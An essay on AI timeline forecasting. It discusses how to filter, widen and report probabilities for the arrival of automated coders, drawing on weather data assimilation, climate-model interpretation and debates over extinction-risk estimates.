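The most serious problem is that every surviving run still uses the original equations. Filtering can account for the surprise only through unusual inputs, because nothing else varies between runs. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance to a different set of equations, under which a speed-up of at least 1.7x had a 30% chance. The probability of seeing that speed-up is then 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% through the original equations and 0.1 × 30% = 3% through the others. Seeing it raises the probability of the alternative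 equations from 10% to 45%. Filtering one model's runs can't produce this change, which may be the most important thing to learn from the measurement.

One possible error in the equations is the weight they give to AI's boost to research. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models have caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks, although the company's published results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic. If a company can catch up without an equally large boost from AI, that boost may matter less to progress than it does in the surviving runs.

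Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. That seems a reasonable response to the filtered result. The February 2027 date assumes that the model's equations and METR's central estimate are both right, and the same measurement cast doubt on the equations.

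### How weather filters fail

Weather services face a similar problem every few hours, when they combine an ensemble with new observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. One method, the particle filter, weights each run by how well it fits the observations. The project's filter discards runs that fit badly, while the particle filter keeps them with a low weight.

Even so, the weights tend to collapse, leaving one run with nearly all the weight. *Particle filters for high-dimensional geoscience applications* (van Leeuwen, Künsch and colleagues, 2018) reports that global forecasts must estimate over a billion variables from more than ten million observations every 6 to 12 hours. No run matches all the observations well, but one usually matches them slightly better than the others, and small differences multiply over many observations. For a large class of particle filters,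 the number of runs needed to prevent collapse grows exponentially with the number of independent observations.

Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, simulated this with up to 100 unknown quantities, measuring each once with an error as large as its initial spread. With 100 quantities, the best run tended to take nearly all the weight, even among 100,000 runs. Allowing for occasional very large measurement errors slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

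In their bell-curve example, weighting the runs by one typical measurement makes them equivalent to about 62% as many equally weighted runs. After 24 measurements, 100,000 runs are equivalent to about one. An AI forecaster who added six independent measurements each quarter would reach that point in a year. Real AI measurements overlap, so the equivalent number of runs falls more slowly, but a surprising result such as 1.7x reduces it far more than a typical one does.

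Weather researchers can copy the runs with high weights and drop the others. Van Leeuwen and colleagues explain that the copies then diverge if the model contains random terms. In a model without random terms, such as METR's simpler one, identical copies would give identical dates.

A more common method, the ensemble Kalman filter, moves the runs towards the observations instead of reweighting them. For a single quantity, the fraction of the distance it moves them, called the gain, is:

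gain = forecast variance / (forecast variance + measurement variance)

If the forecast's spread becomes too small, the gain falls towards zero and the filter stops responding to new measurements. *Ensemble-filtered vortex modeling of strongly disturbed aerodynamic flows* (2020), a study of air flowing past wings, calls this filter divergence. According to *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), it happens almost every time in large models of the atmosphere or ocean unless researchers take steps to prevent it.

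One countermeasure is to inflate the spread by hand. If the forecast and the measurements start with equal variances and the quantity doesn't change, the gain without inflation is 50% for the first measurement, 9% for the tenth and 1% for the hundredth. If the forecaster multiplies the spread by 1.1 before each measurement, the gain never falls below 1 − 1/1.1², or 17%, so the filter can still recover from a mistake.

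Van Leeuwen and colleagues call such remedies "somewhat ad-hoc", and *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* notes that the factor often takes a lot of work to tune. Multiplying the spread mainly makes up for having too few runs. Researchers tend to represent errors in the model itself by adding fresh random noise to each run, which can require many more settings. Someone forecasting AI progress could similarly let the rate of progress vary at random during each run, so that some runs would reach 1.7x without extreme inputs. But they might wait months for one more estimate like METR's to tune that noise against, while weather services can use the next day's observations.

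### Scoring the model every quarter

A reader of the December 2025 model complained that nobody could test it until AC arrived or 2031 ended, and asked for smaller milestones with a record of each forecaster's predictions. The forecasters could provide this fairly easily by freezing the code and inputs at the start of each quarter and publishing the full set of runs for a few quantities, such as the longest time horizon, the leading company's revenue, and coding uplift. At the end of the quarter, they would record the share of runs below each outcome and calculate the CRPS. They would do the same for a simple extrapolation of the trend, since there is little reason to trust a complicated model that can't predict better than one.

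Even without an archive of past forecasts, anyone who has the December 2025 code and inputs can still run that version and compare its forecasts with what happened in 2026. This avoids the hindsight involved in testing today's model against data from the years since 2012.

The record would grow slowly. Tracking four quantities for four quarters gives 16 results, but if their errors are as strongly correlated as those assumed for Todd's forecasts, the 16 provide less information than two independent results.

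Short-range results can also suggest a correction in the wrong direction. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project calculated that if progress stayed at 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, the explosive growth from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, not counting any speed-up from AI. Nine months later, METR estimated that AI's effect on research was ahead of the scenario.

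Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts went through a similar reversal. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged very short timelines less likely than before. If the length of tasks AI could do with 80% reliability kept doubling every 170 days, it would reach a month in four years. Then new models from Anthropic and OpenAI beat Greenblatt's expectations, and so did their successors. Redwood Research later estimated that the doubling time in 2025 was about 3.5 months for 50% reliability. If the task length for 80% reliability doubled that fast, it would reach a month in two and a half years instead of four.

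A good record on such quantities would still leave the date of AC uncertain, because quarterly scores can't test a guess about the time horizon that AC requires. Two versions of a simple trend model that differ only in this guess would get the same scores every quarter but give different dates for AC.

Skill at forecasting benchmark scores may not even carry over to forecasting ordinary work. Naam found a gap between the time horizons implied by test scores and those in OpenAI's own work, and that gap widened between June and October 2026. A model could therefore predict test scores perfectly while getting steadily worse at predicting how much work AI can take over.

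The same goes for events outside the laboratory. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including the size of the largest training run in 2024, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. A good technical record would therefore support the AI Futures Project's dates, which assume no deliberate slowdown, but not a forecast of when AC will arrive if governments or companies might slow development.

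### Borrowing an error rate

The remaining option is to widen the interval by as much as forecasters in other fields should have widened theirs. If errors follow a bell curve with no bias, the records from earlier in the report imply these factors:

| Comparison class | Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Factor for the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the speed of light | 98% | 89% | 1.5 |
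| Todd's five AI forecasts, if they were 80% intervals | 80% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Professional economic forecasters | 53% | 23% | 2.5 |
| Financial executives on stock returns | 80% | 36% | 2.7 |
| Forecasts of energy use and population | 95% | 52% | 2.8 |

The choice of reference class can nearly double the widening factor, and no class is obviously right. Todd's forecasts are closest in subject, but there are only five, and the ones that missed underestimated AI progress, a bias that widening doesn't properly correct. Like AI timelines, energy forecasts look years ahead and depend on politics and investment, but energy use can't accelerate its own growth. The executives supply the most data, but the quantity they forecast has little to do with AI.

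None of these classes concerns the date when a technology first arrives. A forecaster might prefer a record of such dates, but that record could easily be misleading. Suppose experts gave intervals for the arrival of ten inventions. Six arrived within their intervals, and the other four still don't exist, though their intervals have ended. Someone who checks only the inventions that have arrived will find that every interval was right, when the true figure is 60%. The missing cases are all late, so a correction based on the other six would leave the late end of a forecast's interval too early.

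A forecaster can also choose the reference class to suit a conclusion, perhaps without noticing. Someone who doubts that AI will soon transform research will think of fusion power, while someone who expects it will think of the recent run of underestimates. Forecasters can reduce this risk by choosing the class before calculating the corrected interval and showing the result for at least one other class.

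### A worked correction

Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for AC is a good candidate because it was by far the narrowest of the three. Its 10% date is January 2027, its median is November 2027 and its 90% date is April 2030. These dates are about 5, 15 and 44 months after mid-August 2026. The 10% and 90% figures are each close to a factor of 3 from the median, so a lognormal distribution with a median of 15 months and a middle 80% of 5 to 45 months fits well.

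The correction rests on these assumptions:

1. Errors are proportional to the wait, so the widening applies to its logarithm. Stretching the dates themselves would put some of the probability before the forecast was made.
2. The factor is 1.5, as for Todd's forecasts and the speed of light. The executives' 2.7 serves as the alternative.
3. The median is right, except in the last row of the table, where METR's report shortens the median wait by a third, to 10 months. That figure is a guess. Someone who trusts the filtered model would shorten it more, and someone who agrees with Tadepalli might hardly change it.
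4. No company had reached AC by 5 December 2026, which removes all the probability before that date.
5. Nobody deliberately slows AI down, as in the original forecast.

With a factor of 1.5, the ends of the interval are 3^1.5, or 5.2 times, from the median. The wait then runs from 2.9 to 78 months, or from November 2026 to February 2033. This distribution puts 14% of its probability before 5 December. Removing that and scaling up the rest gives the second row:

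| Correction | 10% date | Median | 90% date | Chance by January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No widening | February 2027 | December 2027 | June 2030 | 87% |
| Spread × 1.5 | February 2027 | March 2028 | November 2033 | 74% |
| Spread × 2.7 | February 2027 | June 2029 | December 2062 | 54% |
| Spread × 1.5, median wait a third shorter | January 2027 | October 2027 | October 2031 | 82% |

The first three rows have the same 10% date. Widening the spread puts more probability on very early dates, but most of those have already passed without AC, so nearly all the effect is at the late end. The widening also moves the median later, by 18 months with the executives' factor, although the correction was meant to change only the width.

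Widening the forecast for a milestone that could be close therefore also makes it later, which is the opposite of what METR's report suggested. Shortening the wait by a third more than cancels the effect of the 1.5 on the median and brings the median back to within a month of the date Kokotajlo published. The second row is defensible for someone who gives METR's report little weight, and the fourth for someone who gives it moderate weight. The choice of comparison class moves the 90% date by 29 years, compared with two years for the choice between these rows.

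## Stating the result: probability, model range or neither

After correction, Kokotajlo's forecast put the chance of AC by January 2030 anywhere from 54% to 87%. Whichever figure a forecaster picks, readers need to know what kind of claim it is. Climate researchers have argued about this for years. Stephenson, Collins and colleagues point out in *Statistical problems in the probabilistic prediction of climate change* that climate models produce runs, not probabilities, and that someone has to decide what a set of runs implies about the real world.

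### Whose probability is it?

The simplest answer is that the figure is the forecaster's own degree of belief. The statistician Jonathan Rougier takes roughly this view in *Probabilistic Inference for Future Climate Using an Ensemble of Climate Model Evaluations* (2007), which treats a climate model as a tool for making probability statements about the climate. Using it always requires a judgement about the model's imperfections. On this view, Halstead's 60% chance of AC by January 2030 is the result, and the model's 70% was an input to it.

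The main argument for this view is that people have to act. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a precaution that saves $100 million if AC arrives before January 2030 and is worthless otherwise. The precaution pays if the probability is above 10%. A manager who refuses to name a probability will still either spend the money or keep it, and so act as if the probability were above or below 10%. Stating the probability lets other people challenge it. Building a simulation also makes the forecaster write down every assumption and accept what they jointly imply. titotal could find the bug in the AI 2027 model only because its authors had turned their reasoning into code.

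In *Whose Probabilities?* (2010), the philosopher Wendy Parker defends a middle ground between those who turn climate ensembles into probabilities and those who refuse to. She sets three requirements. Roughly, the people who publish a probability should believe it (ownership), have good reasons for it (justification), and get about the same figure from other reasonable assumptions (robustness).

The model's 70% fails the test of ownership because Halstead didn't believe it. The 60% passes, but Halstead's reasons support lowering the model's figure without establishing exactly how much. The 60% also isn't robust, since Lifland arrived at 50% and Kokotajlo at just under 90% using the same equations with their own inputs and adjustments. It is Halstead's probability, so a newspaper would be wrong to attribute it to "the model" or to the AI Futures Project.

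Even a sincere probability can be too precise. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues, in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, note that people sometimes have no definite degree of belief. Halstead might have been equally comfortable with 55% or 65%. The evidence can also conflict, as in their imagined case of two models of the Pacific climate cycle that rest on different plausible mechanisms and give very different chances of La Niña, its cool phase. Averaging the two would hide the conflict.

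Katzav and colleagues describe two situations that clearly justify a full probability distribution. In one, forecasters have checked many similar forecasts against outcomes. In the other, extremely well-confirmed theory shows how much the model's simplifications matter, as the theory of gravity does for the motion of planets. Weather forecasts meet the first condition, but forecasts of AC meet neither. *Guidance information or probability forecast* (2012) questions whether even corrected weather ensembles can yield "sustainable odds", meaning probabilities that someone could rationally use as probabilities.

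How much false precision matters depends on the decision. The company with a 10% threshold should buy the precaution whether the probability is 55% or 65%. If the precaution cost $60 million, the company's choice would depend on which of those figures it used.

### Runs as possibilities

Some climate researchers refuse to weight the runs. In *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007) argue that turning runs of complex climate models into probabilities for the real world misleads people. Their three reasons also apply to AI timeline models. The climate of the late 21st century will be in a state that nobody has observed, so forecasting it means extrapolating. Researchers replace a climate model long before its forecasts can be checked. Researchers also know in advance that no choice of inputs would make the model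 match the real climate in every way that matters.

The runs are still useful under this view. In lecture slides, Stainforth calls their range a "non-discountable envelope" and a "lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". Planners can't dismiss anything inside the range, and the real outcome may lie outside it. Many runs landing near a date doesn't make that date more likely, since the modeller may have tried many similar versions. Stainforth (2024) still used these terms 17 years after the original paper.

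The philosopher Gregor Betz defends a related position called possibilism. Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, summarises it as the view that a model with assumptions we know to be false can show what might happen but not how probable it is. Betz also argues that scientists who advise on policy should not present precise probabilities.

Dethier replies that all scientific models contain false assumptions. Astronomers treat planets as points with no size and still predict their motion well. Climate models also deserve some trust, since even those of the 1970s predicted quite well how much the Earth would warm for a given rise in greenhouse gases. Precise probabilities may overstate what we know, but calling a result merely possible, as possibilism does, leaves out what we know about how well such models predict.

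Possibilism is also poorly suited to extremes. If independent models each have a 5% chance of giving an extreme result, you need 14 of them for an even chance of seeing one, because 1 − 0.95^14 is 51%. A collection of ten models may therefore leave out the outcomes that planners most need to consider. Researchers who know that their models cluster too tightly can widen a probability distribution to allow for this, but a possibilist can't, because possibilism doesn't use one.

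A Monte Carlo forecast has the opposite problem, because its range keeps growing with more runs. With the lognormal distribution that fits Kokotajlo's August forecast, which has a median wait of 15 months, the latest AC arrival in 100 runs is typically about 10 years away. In 10,000 runs it is typically about 33 years away, and in a million about 78. Anyone who wants to report possibilities from such a model should choose and defend limits for the inputs instead of reporting the earliest and latest runs.

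Dethier suggests a compromise by comparing probabilities with decimal places. Scientists round a measurement to avoid claiming too much precision, but they round only at the end, because rounding at every step can add up to a large error. Forecasters could likewise use precise probabilities throughout the calculation and publish a coarser result. This approach suits AI forecasts well. Halstead needed weights to combine the three anchors but did not have to publish the result as a single number.

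### A range of probabilities or a confidence rating

A report can state its result more coarsely as a range of probabilities, such as 50% to 90%, or as a single probability with a separate rating of the evidence behind it. The IPCC does the latter when it calls a range "likely" and adds that it has medium or high confidence in the finding.

*Conceptualizing uncertainty*, Harris's thesis on why the IPCC has two scales, also discusses what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the weight of evidence. Suppose one forecaster says 60% because an event happened in 6 of 10 similar cases, and another says 60% because it happened in 600 of 1,000. If the event then fails to happen in the next three cases, the first forecaster's figure drops to 6/13, or 46%, while the second's stays at almost 60%. The confidence rating shows how easily the probability could change, which is useful to anyone who can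 wait for more evidence.

How to act on a range or a rating is less obvious. *Climate Change Assessments* investigates how the IPCC's framework could guide decisions through a formal model. One workable rule is to demand more confidence when more is at stake, which means considering a wider range. The company with the 10% threshold can act on a range of 50% to 90%, because all of it is above the threshold. A threshold of 70% would fall inside the range, so the company would have to decide on other grounds, such as whether it could survive the loss. Taking the midpoint would reduce the range to a single number, which the forecaster had declined to give.

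Katzav and colleagues think that ranges improve on single probabilities but keep their main problems, since the forecaster still has to justify both ends of the range. They also object to confidence ratings because these suggest that somebody knows how far to trust the distribution. Grossi goes further and concludes that the unknown ways of surviving leave no sensible basis for a probability of AI catastrophe, or even for a range. A forecaster can offer at most a probability that depends on an assumption about what is missing.

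These objections are much stronger for catastrophe than for AC, where forecasters can measure some of the steps along the way. A rating can also avoid false precision if it comes with grounds the reader can check, as in "low confidence, because all the forecasts use the same equations."

### Should policy use probabilities of extinction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of AI existential risk. They accept that one can in principle give a probability to a unique event, and they don't object to companies using such figures privately. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably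 accept.

They see only three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use the record of similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but there is no such theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament that began in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of their estimates were close to zero. The choice of calculation can matter almost as much as the choice of forecaster. Froolow got 1.6% with one calculation and 9.7% with another, using the same survey answers.

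Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record wouldn't show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take around 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy.

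The figure of 100 million is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions far outweighs the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, of which only about 1,000 would concern events with a true probability below 1%. A determined organiser could run such a test for rare everyday events. The figure of 100 million therefore exaggerates the difficulty, but the conclusion still holds because the test wouldn't show that the winner could judge the risk of extinction.

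They also suspect that forecasters overstate extinction risk. One reason they give is that scoring rules reward someone with a wide range of estimates for reporting the mean, when the median may be closer to what we would call the person's true belief. This argument is weaker, because the mean is the right figure to report, as it was for Froolow's runs. Their other reason, that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters, is more convincing.

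Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and suggested that policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for deciding who must argue first, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

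Governments also prepare for many dangers without agreeing on their probability. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with the scenarios that defence planners use. Planners don't wait for a consensus on the chance of a war over Taiwan. They ask whether it is plausible, would have serious consequences and would need preparation. The comparison shows that governments can act without agreed probabilities. It doesn't show which costly restrictions are worthwhile, because planning for a war costs far less than halting an industry.

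A single probability of extinction is hard to use as a guide to policy because it depends on what people do about the risk. Stainforth and colleagues compare it to the chance of drowning, which is low in the shower and much higher off a beach with a strong undertow. Swimmers need to know how dangerous each place is, not how likely they are to choose the beach. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend forecasting what would happen under different policies, since an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given measure would reduce it.

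Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to every AI forecast. They favour forecasting milestones, as long as people can agree on whether a milestone has happened. In their example, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in university exams, which has little bearing on the economy. AC matters a great deal but is hard to verify. A company will never have to choose between losing its engineers and losing its AI, so even its own staff may disagree about the date from which it would rather lose the engineers.

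### Planning for a wide range of dates

A forecast can also guide plans even if no one settles on a best estimate. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of deciding whether AI's biggest effects will come early or late. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a narrow range, and many of them give wide ranges. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, and the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 3 to 100 years away.

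Ord uses one of Kokotajlo's forecasts to show how much a single date leaves out. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, four years away. Most people would take that to mean three to five years, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would take one year or less and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25. The forecast put a 28% chance on such AI arriving in the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on all later ones. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would therefore have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

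Ord concludes that governments should hedge against early dates, because those would leave them the least time to prepare. But he also concludes that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field. A book takes about five years to have much influence. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so a book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Uncertainty also doesn't allow officials to pick whichever date they prefer, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't.

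This advice is sound, but the width of the range matters less than Ord suggests. The book's expected value depends on the chance that AI arrives before the book has had its effect. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. An author who accepted the upper figure, and thought such AI would make the book useless, should expect it to keep at most 35% of its value, however far the range extends into later years. Disagreement among forecasters is also a poor measure of how wide a range should be, since they can share a mistake. In July 2026 Ord still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

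### One forecast in three forms

The August 2026 forecast shows how the choice of reading changes what a forecaster would publish. As Halstead's own probability, it would read:

In August 2026, Halstead gave AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, if nobody deliberately slows AI development. The model's figures were 70% and nearly 90%, which Halstead thought were too confident.

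Someone who treats the runs only as possibilities would write:

> The AI Futures Model can give arrival dates for AC before 2030 or after 2035 when run with input values that Halstead considers plausible. AC could also arrive at a time that no run produced. The share of runs near a date does not show how likely that date is.

As a range with a rating, using all three forecasters' final figures, it would read:

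> If nobody deliberately slows AI development, the chance that AC arrives by January 2030 is between 50% and 90%. We have low confidence in this range because the forecasters behind it use the same equations and nobody has tested enough forecasts of this kind.

A company deciding on a precaution can use the first and last of these statements. For AC, it is probably best to publish both, so that readers see one person's belief and how far colleagues differ from it. The statement about possibilities suits superintelligence better, because the model's inputs for that stage are little more than guesses.

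Whichever form forecasters choose, they should tell readers enough to redo the judgement. For Halstead's forecast, that would include:

| What to tell the reader | Halstead's forecast of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The event and the conditions | AC by January 2030, with progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| What varied between runs | Inputs such as today's coding uplift, its doubling time and the improvement of AI's research taste; the method of setting the capability that AC requires |
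| What stayed the same | The main equations; the schedules for computing power and staff; no speed-up in making chips |
| Who chose the ranges | Halstead, by judgement, drawing on surveys and test results |
| The model's figure | 70% |
| The adjusted figure | 60% |
| The reason for the gap | Unreliable or poorly aligned AI may help engineers less, and the model may omit things nobody has thought of; faster progress in research taste and more spending on chips partly offset this |
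| Tests against outcomes | None for AC |
| News since publication | METR's November estimate of AI's effect on research, which was higher than the forecasters expected |

Katzav and colleagues would also have the forecaster state how they get from the runs to a claim about the real world. They list six possible judgements, ranging from treating the real outcome as if it were one more run to deciding that the runs are no guide to probability at all. In between, the forecaster might correct the runs for a known error, or judge that their range has some stated chance of containing the truth. Publishing the raw share of runs that produce an outcome as its probability amounts to treating the real outcome as one more run, and few AI forecasters would defend that judgement if asked.

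Forecasters should also publish the adjusted distribution in a form that other modellers can use. Katzav and colleagues found that researchers who study the effects of climate change usually take their inputs from inside the range of the climate models, although the IPCC allows a substantial chance that the truth lies outside that range. The same thing could easily happen with AI. An economist who fed the raw August runs into a model of job losses would put the chance of AC arriving after January 2035 at just over 10%, although Halstead's own figure was 20%.
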